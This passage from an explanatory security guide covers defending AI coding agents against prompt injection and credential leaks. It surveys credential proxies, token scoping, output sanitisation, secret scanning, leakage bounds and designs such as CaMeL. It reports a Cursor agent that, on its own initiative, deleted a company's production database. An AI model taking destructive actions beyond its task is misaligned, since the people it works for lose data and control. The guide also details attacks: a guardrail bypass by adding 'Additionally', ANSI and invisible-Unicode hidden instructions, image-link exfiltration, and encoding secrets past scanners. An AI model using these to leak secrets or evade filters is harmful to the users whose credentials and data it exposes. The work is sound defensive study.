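1. The maintainer has stored the real token on the host, usually in the operating system's password store. Inside the sandbox, the token's variable contains a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`.
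2. A program in the sandbox sends its request, with the placeholder where the token belongs.
3. The proxy, which runs on the host, intercepts the request and compares its destination with the domains approved for that token.
4. If the destination matches, the proxy overwrites the authentication header, a labelled field at the start of the request, with the real token. It then forwards the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
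5. GitHub's answer returns to the sandbox through the proxy.

If the planted "diagnostic" command prints the environment, it reveals only the placeholder, and posting that in a public comment does no harm. Sending the placeholder to the attacker's server doesn't expose the token either, because the proxy inserts the token only for approved domains. The proxy should also block some uploads like the one in the Cowork attack, because it would overwrite the attacker's key in the header with the owner's.

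The destination of a request has to come from a trusted source. In February 2026, Check Point Research disclosed a flaw that let a malicious repository change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests. According to GitGuardian, Claude Code then sent the user's API key to the attacker before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic had fixed the flaw before the disclosure. With a credential proxy, the redirected request would have contained only a placeholder for the key.

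Security also depends on where in a request the proxy can insert a secret. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* said that, for custom secrets, the proxy replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared in a request. If an agent set up this way had posted a public GitHub comment containing the placeholder for its GitHub token, the proxy would have written the real token into the comment. Docker's proxy now replaces these placeholders only in specified headers, so it would leave the one in the comment unchanged.

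A service may also repeat a secret in its reply, for example in an error message that shows the request's headers. For custom secrets, the proxy searches the reply for the value it inserted, including in several common encodings, and masks it. Docker says this cannot guarantee secrecy, because a service might split the value across several fields, and the proxy does not inspect messages sent over WebSockets, a type of long-lived connection.

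The proxy can fetch a secret when needed by running a command on the host, such as `gh auth token`. If the agent can edit a script that this command uses, an attacker who controls the agent can run code outside the sandbox, where the real credentials are. Docker tells users to keep such scripts, and any configuration they load, out of folders that the sandbox can write to.

### Encrypted traffic and sign-in

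Most of these requests use HTTPS, which encrypts everything between the program and the service. A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic cannot change a header inside it. Anthropic describes several ways to add the secret anyway:

| Arrangement | How the secret gets in | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted request to a local proxy | The proxy adds the key, then encrypts the request for the rest of its journey | The program must let the user choose the address it contacts; Claude Code does so for its model requests |
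| Decrypting proxy | The proxy decrypts the request, changes the header and encrypts it again | Programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate |
| Custom tool | The agent calls a narrow tool, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request | Somebody has to write a tool for each kind of action |

The decrypting proxy is the most general option but the hardest to maintain. Some programs also ignore the standard settings that send traffic through a proxy. The `fetch` function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. If the sandbox blocks all other network access, such a program can't connect, and users may be tempted to give it a real token and direct access.

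Docker's proxy adds secrets only to HTTPS requests, since an unencrypted request would expose the secret to anyone who can observe the traffic. It still forwards unencrypted requests that the network rules permit, but without the secret.

Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a sign-in system in which the user approves access in a browser and the service returns a token, often with a refresh token that can obtain new ones later. If these tokens reach the sandbox, the agent holds a working credential despite the proxy. Docker prevents this for supported agents by handling the exchange on the host and giving the sandbox a placeholder.

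The protection has exceptions. A package that adds an agent to Docker's system can turn on a `passthrough` setting, which sends the real token into the sandbox. The earlier documentation also warned that Docker did not support protected OAuth sign-in for third-party agents, so signing in from inside the sandbox would store the real token there. A user can check for this by signing in with a test account and searching the sandbox's files and variables for a real token instead of the placeholder.

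### How much is a stolen token worth?

Each token's permissions still matter because some programs need a real token and a proxy can have flaws. An ordinary login to GitHub's command-line program produces a token that covers every repository the user can access. GitHub also offers tokens limited to chosen repositories and permissions. An application registered with GitHub can obtain a token that expires after an hour.

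The following invented example measures exposure in repository-hours, the number of repositories a thief could use multiplied by the hours for which the token works:

| | Valid for one hour | Valid for one year |
|---|---|---|
| One repository | 1 | 8,760 |
| 200 repositories | 200 | 1,752,000 |

The owner can reduce the largest figure by revoking the token, but people are often slow to do so. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* cites a Verizon report in which the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository was 94 days. In that time, a thief with the broad token would have had about 451,000 repository-hours of access. GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

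Repository-hours do not measure harm, because a program can copy a large repository within an hour, and the one repository the token can reach may be the most important one. A short lifetime mostly helps against a thief who uses the token later or wants lasting access. While the token is valid, only its scope limits an attack.

A company called PocketOS lost its production database and backups in nine seconds. According to the founder's account in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, an agent working in Cursor on a routine task in a test environment ran into a credential mismatch and, on its own initiative, tried to fix it by using an API token to delete live infrastructure. A token without permission to delete anything would have prevented the loss, but a one-hour expiry time would have made no difference.

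A token's permissions can be broader than its purpose suggests. Aembit, which sells access management for software, describes a key that was associated with managing internet domains but could also remove storage volumes. If a service offers only one kind of token, users cannot narrow its permissions. They can put a tool that allows only specific operations between the agent and the service, or keep the token away from the agent.

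A proxy's refresh interval can be mistaken for a token's lifetime. Docker's proxy keeps the result of `gh auth token` for 55 minutes by default and then runs the command again, but the token itself may remain valid for months. Stored secrets for standard services are also available to every sandbox unless the user restricts them to one.

### Whose authority is the agent using?

Agents often use an employee's own credentials. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that this is common among agents that employees build in customer databases and project trackers, and that companies' usual controls miss these agents. When an agent acts through a person's account, it is hard to tell the agent's actions from the person's in the service's logs. Revoking the credential to stop the agent may also lock out the employee.

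Giving the agent its own account solves both problems and lets an administrator grant it fewer permissions. But an agent that serves a whole company may accumulate all the access its users need. A junior employee could then ask it for documents that only the finance department may open.

Delegated authorisation addresses this by recording both parties. The harness exchanges the user's token for a new one that identifies the user as the person represented and the agent as the party acting. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard published in 2020, defines a format for doing so. The service can then allow only what the user, the agent and the current task all permit:

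allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

If the maintainer can change 200 repositories, the agent's account can change 20 of them, and the task concerns one, the token should cover only that one. The standard doesn't set these limits, so someone has to configure them and the service has to enforce them. The token also identifies only the maintainer and the agent, not the stranger who wrote the bug report, even if the stranger's text caused the request.

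### A fooled agent can misuse a credential without stealing it

Norm Hardy described this weakness in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. A company's compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected folder, which also contained the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write.

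A credential proxy can be misused in the same way. It can check that a request came from the agent's sandbox and is going to an approved service, but not whether the maintainer or a planted instruction prompted it. If the token allows the agent to delete a branch, an agent fooled by such an instruction can delete it through the proxy without seeing the token.

Researchers at Noma Labs demonstrated the problem in July 2026 with an attack called GitLost, which GitGuardian recounts. They targeted GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a service that keeps secrets out of the agent's container. The workflow could read public issues and an organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers wrote a plausible issue asking the agent to retrieve information from those repositories. GitHub's guardrails blocked some versions of the text, but adding the word "Additionally" got past them.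 The agent fetched the README file of a private repository and posted it in a public comment.

The attackers in GitLost never obtained a credential, so a credential proxy would have made no difference. Giving the agent access to only the one public repository would have stopped the leak, whatever instructions the issue contained.

The same distinction applies to SSH keys. Docker's system can forward requests from the sandbox to an SSH agent, which is not an AI agent but a small program that stores keys and signs data with them. Code in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot copy a key. While the connection is open, however, hostile code can use any key in the SSH agent to log in to servers that the network rules allow, or to sign commits in the maintainer's name. Docker turns forwarding on by default, except for packages in its newest format, which must request it. The maintainer should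 turn it off when the task doesn't need it.

Preventing theft still makes misuse harder. Someone who has copied a token can use it from any computer, at any speed, after the agent has stopped. Without the token, the attacker has to work through the agent. NVIDIA found that tight network limits forced its own testers to do this. This approach was slower and less reliable, partly because the agent sometimes started refusing requests and the testers had to restart sessions.

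### Limiting methods, paths and recipients

A proxy that can read requests can also refuse some of them. Every web request has a method, such as GET for reading or POST for creating something, and a path that identifies what it concerns. For the bug fix, the rules for GitHub's programming interface might look like this:

```
allow  GET   /repos/example/widget/issues/412
allow  POST  /repos/example/widget/pulls
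refuse everything else
```

The agent can read the issue and open a pull request, but it cannot post a comment, because comments use a different path, or fetch a private repository, as happened in GitLost. The proxy applies these rules no matter how the program makes the request, so disguising a shell command does not get around them.

Some services put the important information in the body of the request, which rules about methods and paths don't cover. GitHub's alternative interface, GraphQL, uses POST requests to a single path for both searches and changes. Git uploads code to one path per repository and names the branch in the data, so a path rule cannot allow a new branch but forbid changes to the main one. The proxy would have to interpret the data correctly, or the repository could block direct pushes to the main branch.

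Programs exempted from the sandbox can bypass the proxy. Apache Magpie runs the `gh` program outside Claude Code's sandbox so that `gh` can use a token the agent cannot read, but the sandbox's network rules then don't apply to `gh`. The project relies on asking the user before `gh` changes anything on GitHub, which is a weak safeguard if the user has stopped reading the prompts.

Limits on recipients work best when the main danger is sending something to the wrong recipient. A payment tool can refuse accounts the user has never paid, and an email tool can refuse addresses outside the company. These limits do little for the bug-fixing agent. It can send changes only to its own project, but the pull requests there are public, so it can still leak a confidential file. Checking outgoing text for secrets could catch some of these leaks.

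The measures have different effects on three versions of the bug-report attack:

| Measure, used alone | Print the secrets and post them | Copy a private repository into a comment | Hide a back door in the bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove secrets from the environment | Blocks the planted command, but another could search files or run `gh auth token` | No effect if `gh` is still logged in | No effect |
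| Credential proxy | Exposes only placeholders | No effect | No effect |
| Repository token for one project and one hour | Exposes a less useful token; the model's API key still leaks | Blocked | No effect |
| Separate account for the agent | Both secrets still leak, but the maintainer's own account is safe | Blocked only if the account lacks access | Pull request is clearly labelled as the agent's |
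| Limits on methods and paths | Blocks the comment, but the agent could put the secrets in a pull request | Blocked | No effect |

Using the proxy with a narrow token and path limits stops the first two attacks. It also reduces what an attacker can gain from the model's API key. Hostile code that can reach the model's provider through the proxy can still run up the maintainer's bill, so the harness should make model requests from outside the sandbox and block shell commands from reaching the provider.

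None of these measures removes the back door, but limiting the agent to pull requests at least lets a person or another program inspect the change before it reaches users. The repository should enforce that limit by requiring approval from an account the agent cannot use.

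## What should be checked in the text that enters and leaves the agent?

A person who reviews the agent's pull request can judge only what the screen shows, which may differ from what the model read or wrote. Output sanitisation means removing or neutralising dangerous content in text before another program, a model or a person receives it. The bug-fixing agent needs it on three paths:

| Path | What can go wrong | Where the check belongs |
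|---|---|---|
| Command output to the model | A printed secret goes to the model's provider and stays in the prompt; invisible characters carry instructions | The harness, before it adds the output to the prompt |
| Agent's output to a person's screen | Terminal codes hide or replace text; an image or link sends data out | The program that draws the screen |
| Agent's output to a public place or another program | A comment exposes a secret; another program runs part of the text as code | The tool that sends the text, outside the sandbox |

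A program that deletes every character of a certain kind is guaranteed to remove them all, however clever the attacker is. No check can be guaranteed to recognise every secret or malicious request, as the failures of injection filters showed.

### Terminal codes can hide text from the user

Terminals treat some sequences that begin with the escape character (byte `1b` in hexadecimal) as commands to change the colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows how a malicious tool could use them against Claude Code. In one example, the tool returned a few sentences about the user's computers, with codes that turned one sentence white on a white background. The user could not see that sentence, but the model read it and recommended downloading Python packages from the attacker's server. In another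 example, the codes moved the cursor back up so that a fake report of a clean security scan covered an instruction to send out the environment variables. Claude Code 0.2.76, the version the firm tested, did not filter these codes.

The same trick can mislead users about what they are approving. Kim and colleagues discuss a flaw in AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, that let codes in a fetched web page reach the console and mislead the person approving commands. CVE Reports' *ANSI Escape Sequence Injection in OpenClaw ACP Prompts* (2026) describes a similar flaw in OpenClaw, where the codes were in a tool's metadata.

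The model can also write terminal codes itself. In Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had a small command-line program summarise a hostile web page, and the model's answer recoloured and cleared the screen. He found that model output could also copy text to the user's clipboard. Some terminals run a pasted command immediately if it ends with a line break.

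Trail of Bits recommends replacing every escape character with a visible placeholder before text reaches the terminal. Any text that an escape sequence was hiding then appears on the screen, next to the harmless remains of the sequence. This doesn't stop every trick, because Rehberger also erased text with the backspace character, which needs no escape sequence. He suggests an allowlist of characters, or printing control characters visibly, as `cat -v` does. The harness can add its own colours after cleaning the text, so the main loss is the colouring from programs such as test runners.

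### Characters that people cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters that screens don't display but models can read. Its Tags block has an invisible counterpart for each printable character on an English keyboard, and several leading models follow instructions written in these counterparts. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) traces this technique, known as the ASCII Smuggler, to Rehberger's work in 2024. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests models on it and on a second technique, which uses one zero-width character for 0 and a different one for 1. The second technique needs eight invisible characters for each character of the original text, so the instruction "Reply VIOLET" takes up 96.

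| Characters | Ordinary use | How an attacker can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales | One invisible character per letter |
| Zero-width characters | Marking line breaks; correct spelling in Persian | Eight invisible characters per letter |
| Variation selectors | Choosing how a symbol or emoji looks | 256 different invisible characters |
| Direction controls | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English | Displaying text in a different order from the one stored |

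An attacker could hide the "diagnostic" command in a bug report this way. The maintainer would read the report in a browser, see nothing odd and ask the agent to fix the bug. The harness can catch these characters by checking each character's number, without interpreting the text.

Deciding which characters to remove is difficult. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a data file. A filter that removed both categories would still miss the variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) found that model tokenizers process those too. An allowlist of the scripts and symbols a project uses is safer than a list of forbidden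 characters.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) treats the removal of invisible characters as lossless, so its system enforces this step from the first day but only trials the stages that alter wording. Removal is nearly lossless for English source code, but not for Persian text or for a test file that contains such characters on purpose. If the harness replaces each invisible character with a visible code such as `<U+200B>` instead of deleting it, the model and the user can both see that it was there.

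Removing invisible characters only ensures that the maintainer sees the same text the model receives. It does not block instructions written in visible text.

### Links and images that send data by themselves

Many chat programs and web pages display Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and load any images it refers to. If an attacker gets the agent to include an image whose address is on the attacker's server and ends with a stolen password, the reader's browser sends the password when it requests the image, even if the reader clicks nothing. The sandbox's network rules don't prevent this, because the request comes from the browser. Chat programs that fetch a preview of every link create the same problem.

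Microsoft had to patch a leak known as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a specially crafted email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user.

Terminals have similar weaknesses. Rehberger produced clickable links containing data from the prompt. The terminal in the VS Code editor displayed them but asked for confirmation before opening one. Apple's Terminal does not support clickable links, but codes in the output could make it look up a domain name. An attacker who runs the server for that domain can read stolen data placed in the name.

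The program that displays the agent's text should therefore not fetch anything automatically. It can show an image as a plain link with the full address and ask the user before opening it. An allowlist of image hosts is more convenient, but an attacker may be able to receive data through an approved host, as happened in the Cowork attack.

Checking only the agent's final message would miss leaks that happen earlier. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured leaks by monitoring network traffic and found that an agent's tool calls could send data out while its visible answer looked clean. Egress control has to block those outbound requests.

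### Escaping text for the program that will read it

The title of the agent's pull request may appear on a web page and later in a script that prepares a release. A browser could read an unescaped `<` in the title as the start of code, so the page should write it as `&lt;`, which browsers display as an ordinary character. The script should pass the title to other programs as a separate argument, for the same reason as the `run_tests` wrapper. Text that is safe for one program can be dangerous for another, so each program should escape the text at the moment it inserts it, when the format is known.

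Escaping works much less well for text sent to a model, because natural language has no fixed grammar. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examines attacks that imitate the marks separating one piece of data from the next. A model may accept many marks as separators, so the sanitiser has to strip a broad range of characters, including some that URLs and file paths need. Stripping these characters made attacks fail more often but greatly reduced utility.

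When a program expects structured data, the tool can check it against a fixed schema. The schema for `propose_change` might require a title of at most 80 printable characters on one line and reject any extra fields. The check is deterministic, but it only guarantees the form of the data, so a valid title can still be false or contain a password.

### How does software recognise a secret?

Programs often print credentials by mistake. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found 1,371 accidental leaks in 437 skills, and 1,007 of those leaks came through logs, debugging output and replies from services. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes a case where an agent reads credentials to debug a database connection and later copies them into a new document that needs only the host and address.

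Redaction software looks for secrets in three ways:

- **Exact match** searches for values the software already knows, such as those in a credential proxy. It rarely raises false alarms on long random values, but it cannot find a secret that nobody registered.
- **Pattern rules** look for known formats, such as the fixed prefix of a GitHub token. Some rules also require a related word nearby.
- **Randomness** checks flag strings that look too irregular to be ordinary words. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of its i-th distinct character.

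*SecretSifter* (2026) combines 134 format rules, 52 rules that need a vendor's name or similar keyword nearby, and an entropy threshold of 3.5 to detect secrets. A string of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n, so a password of 11 characters or fewer cannot reach the threshold. A 40-character Git commit hash typically scores about 3.7 although it is not secret, so SecretSifter has extra rules to suppress such false alarms.

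### How often does redaction fail?

In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested three scanners on ten types of artificial credential and on 292,527 lines of real code. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a small language model that marks secrets and personal data. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) planted 852 credentials in artificial agent sessions and tried to replace them with placeholders.

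| Method | Secrets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 10–20% | 0.21 per 1,000 lines of code |
| TruffleHog | 40% | 0.23 per 1,000 lines of code |
| GitHub Autopilot's scanner | 0% | 0.03 per 1,000 lines of code |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter, on code | 3.5% of the secret text | 25% of the text it flagged |
| Placeholder redaction, in agent sessions | 23.5% | Not reported |

These figures are not enough to rank the tools. Mishra, who wrote the Autopilot scanner, does not claim that it is better, because each tool found either all or none of the credentials of a given type, which leaves only ten independent observations. Most of the false alarms from Gitleaks and TruffleHog came from Autopilot's own repository, which contains many test credentials. TruffleHog also did much better when a file contained several credentials, as real configuration files often do.

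A single character in or after a credential can make a scanner miss it. Gitleaks missed six of the nine credential types it normally recognises when a closing parenthesis, comma or ampersand followed the credential. Web addresses often have an ampersand after a key. Autopilot's scanner missed one type of key whenever the key ended in a hyphen, as about one in 64 should.

OpenAI's model depends on context instead. On short artificial examples, it missed 29% of secrets when a phrase before the secret identified it, and 64% when there was no such clue. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it can also miss new credential formats and mistake harmless hashes and sample keys for secrets.

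False alarms can be far more common in other material. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that SecretFinder, a pattern-based scanner, raised 1,402 false alarms in a test on web applications that contained 194 real credentials. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), an automated search of source code flagged 433 skills for printing credentials, but only 22 printed a real one.

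A false alarm can do more harm in text the agent reads than in text it publishes. At Gitleaks' rate, an agent that reads 50,000 lines of code would trigger about ten false alarms. If the harness redacts a commit hash in command output, the agent may be unable to finish its task. A false alarm on an outgoing pull request only delays it until someone looks, so the publishing tool can be stricter. GitHub's agent service also holds back an agent's writes until checks have run.

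### Why encoding or splitting defeats a pattern

A pattern matches one written form of a secret, but the same information can be written in unlimited other forms. Web addresses, for example, write a dollar sign as `%24`. In a test session in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a coding assistant leaked a password while explaining this rule. It gave both the plain and the encoded version, and the benchmark's check would not have caught the encoded version alone. A scanner can decode a few common formats before it searches, but an attacker who controls the agent can choose another reversible change that the scanner does not decode.

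Splitting a secret gets it past a scanner because the scanner's pattern matches only when enough of the secret is in one place. If an agent puts half of a token in one comment and half in another, each half may lack the right prefix or length. A scanner could join the comments before checking them, but it would have to store everything the agent had ever sent and infer which pieces belonged together.

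Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, compared ways of detecting credential theft, using test attacks that included encoded and partial secrets. Simple text matching scored 0.51 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It also flagged 8% of harmless prompts. Their own detector reads the model's internal activity, so it requires access to the model's internals. It scored 0.99, but they describe the results as preliminary.

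The order of the checks also matters. An invisible character in the middle of a token can stop a pattern from matching, so software should remove such characters before it searches for secrets, as Metere's system does. Software should also redact text before copying it. *Towards Secure Logging* (2026) describes a flaw that made Apache Hive, a data-processing system, log queries before redacting them. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent sessions, scans its files again after redaction and documents what its patterns miss, including passwords and several kinds of token. The second scan can catch mistakes in applying the patterns but not secrets that the patterns do not cover.

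### Can redaction leave the agent able to work?

Replacing every sensitive value with a general label can leave an agent unable to complete most tasks. In Xia and Park's tests, this reduced success on 200 tasks to 2.5%, because the model could no longer tell what a path or connection string was for. Their system, SlotGuard, replaces each secret with a fake value in the same format and restores the real one on the user's machine when a tool needs it. It leaked none of the planted credentials, and the four models tested completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks.

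SlotGuard is designed to keep secrets from the model's provider, not from an attacker who controls the agent. If a fooled agent sends the fake value to an attacker's server through a local tool, SlotGuard might replace it with the real secret. To prevent this, it would have to check the destination first, as a credential proxy does.

### How much can a narrow output reveal?

Limiting the number of possible outputs can guarantee a cap on how much an agent leaks, which redaction cannot. Suppose an agent sorts bug reports by choosing one of 16 labels, and the harness rejects anything else. Even if an attacker controls the agent completely, each label can reveal at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so a random 160-bit secret would take at least 40 runs to reveal in full. This limit holds however the agent encodes the secret. It follows from a standard result, restated in *Studying Maximum Information Leakage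 Using Karush-Kuhn-Tucker Conditions* (2009), that the capacity of a deterministic program is the logarithm of its number of possible outputs.

The calculation has to include everything an observer can see. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) counts a rejected output as one more possibility, which makes 17 here. Timing can reveal more than the label does:

| What an observer can see in each run | Possible outcomes | Most bits per run | Runs needed for 160 bits |
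|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 labels | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| One label or a rejection | 17 | 4.1 | 40 |
| One label, and the minute of the hour when it appears | 960 | 9.9 | 17 |
| Any combination of the 16 labels | 65,536 | 16 | 10 |
| A comment with 27 characters of base64, an encoding with 64 symbols | 2¹⁶² | 162 | 1 |

The harness can remove most of the timing information by publishing labels on a fixed schedule. It should also limit how many runs a stranger can trigger, since an attacker could otherwise file 40 bug reports. Replacing the secret regularly also helps because it forces the attacker to start again. Four bits are still enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company plans to close a project. The four-bit limit also does not ensure that the label is correct.

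Free text has no comparable limit unless something caps its length and frequency, and even text that doesn't contain a secret can reveal it. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in a small model's instructions, told the model to keep it secret and asked for lists of random even numbers. They discarded every list that contained the PIN or anything close to it, then calculated how likely the model would be to write the remaining lists if it had been given each possible PIN. With about 20 lists, this method exactly identified 24 of the 50 PINs tested, each of which had 10,000 possible values.

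Most attackers could not do this to a commercial model today, because the attack requires the model's weights and a close approximation of its instructions. The secret in this experiment was also a PIN, which is far shorter than an API key. In a related test, the researchers tried to tell from a single list which of four PINs, if any, was in the instructions. They were right 77% of the time with lists of large numbers, but did no better than chance when the model could use only the numbers from 1 to 10, because the lists were nearly identical.

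An agent that sorts bug reports can choose its output from a fixed set of labels, but the bug-fixing agent has to write code and explain it. A single pull request can hold thousands of secrets, in more forms than any scanner can recognise. Scanning it can catch an accidental leak, but to stop a deliberate one, the maintainer has to keep the secrets where neither the model nor its commands can read them.

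## Can untrusted text be prevented from deciding what the agent does?

In the GitLost attack, the agent took only actions that its owner had permitted, but a stranger's text determined which ones. Some defences therefore restrict which text may influence the agent's decisions. An attacker's text can change the agent's control flow, meaning which tools it calls and in what order, for example through a planted instruction to delete a branch. It can also change the data flow, meaning the values passed to those calls. For example, if the text gives a false email address for a colleague, the agent sends the intended message to the wrong person.

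### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still influence |
|---|---|---|
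| Action selector | The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no; another step combines the answers | The answer about the document that contains the text |
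| Dual model | A privileged model plans and calls tools; a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text | The content of the quarantined model's answers, which may go into a tool call |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the quarantined models | The values the program handles, and any branch that depends on them |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request from the prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The query, and anything the model writes from hostile query results |

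Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Under plan-then-execute, the model plans two actions in advance, reading the calendar and then emailing one fixed address. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry cannot add a third action or change the recipient, but they can change the body of the email.

Such a plan gives very little protection if its tools can do many things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to using only `find` and `mv`, which locate and move files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. If a coding agent's plan is just to call the shell, the plan allows almost any action.

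Map-reduce gives stronger protection where a task splits into separate items. To find invoices in a folder, the software can start one model per file and accept only a yes or a no from each. Text in a malicious file can cause the model to class that file as an invoice, as a forged invoice could, but it cannot affect the other files. A maintainer could sort bug reports the same way.

Willison (2023) proposed the dual-model pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The answer from the quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text, is stored in a named variable, and the privileged model receives only the variable's name. The privileged model can issue a call to send an email to `$VAR`, and ordinary software substitutes the address when it makes the call. The privileged model therefore never reads untrusted text that could contain an instruction.

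Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare three designs for software engineering agents. Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions causes approval fatigue and misses indirect attacks. For example, a manipulated agent can add a malicious package to the code's imports, which the developer later installs. Limiting the agent to trusted documentation and code is safer but greatly reduces what it can do. In the safest design, a quarantined model converts third-party documentation into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The coding agent sees only that description, which contains no explanations or examples.

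A strict format still leaves some room for an attack, because an instruction can be written as a valid function name, such as the 23-character `run_env_and_post_output`. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an injection is unlikely to survive conversion to such a format, which is plausible for a library's documentation. Bug reports are harder to convert. A crash might reduce to an error type, a file and a line number, but a complaint that totals are wrong when an order has two discounts needs ordinary language. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and they recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

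### How CaMeL runs a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a system that combines code-then-execute with a record of where every value came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that the system broke with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

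Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example of a CaMeL program. The user wants the agent to find Bob's email address in a team's "general" channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the list of tools. Before the system fetches any messages, the model writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
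email = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the messages and records their source and who may read them. The privileged model does not see them.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools and has to return an email address. The address inherits the source and permitted readers of the messages.
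4. Before it sends anything, the interpreter runs the policy for `send_direct_message`. The policy is a Python function that examines the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel that gives a false address for Bob and tells the agent to delete the channel. The instruction to delete has no effect, because the program contains no such call. The quarantined model could still return the false address, since it is a valid address. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would then block the outgoing message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such systems mathematically, has a similar example in which an address extracted from an email remains untrusted.

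The same policy would block Bob's real address if it came from the channel, because the interpreter tracks where an address came from, not whether it is correct. A developer could have the program look up Bob in the company directory, or let the user approve the recipient.

A policy can also use the record of permitted readers to limit who receives data. If the program attached a document that only the user and Alice may read, the policy could refuse to send it to Bob, even though the user's request named him.

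CaMeL checks calls against its policies one at a time, while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it starts. Their software translates the program into a finite-state machine, a map of its possible steps, and searches for any path that breaks a rule. One rule requires the agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the search finds a violation, the privileged model gets a description of it and can repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe programs.

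### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's user tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. An early version of their paper gave 67% for CaMeL. Other researchers have measured much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun, using adapted code, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack.

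*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. The model and the adapter probably explain part of the gap on AgentDojo, because CaMeL needs a model that writes correct programs for its interpreter. The AgentDyn result points to a limit of the design itself, since a program written in advance cannot respond to information that nobody anticipated.

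CaMeL also uses more computing. On the median AgentDojo task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports that the quarantined model can take more than ten seconds to read ten emails. Reusing programs for repeated requests and reading structured data with ordinary software cut time and token use by up to half in internal tests.

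Planning in advance takes an especially large amount of computation for agents that operate a graphical interface, because the privileged model has to write a program that covers many screens it has not seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model produced about three times as many output tokens as all the quarantined calls combined.

### Leaks through the program's behaviour

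A program can reveal private data through what it does, even if no argument contains that data. Imagine a program that looks up an exchange rate once for every unpaid invoice:

```
for invoice in unpaid_invoices:
    rate = fetch("https://rates.example/today")
```

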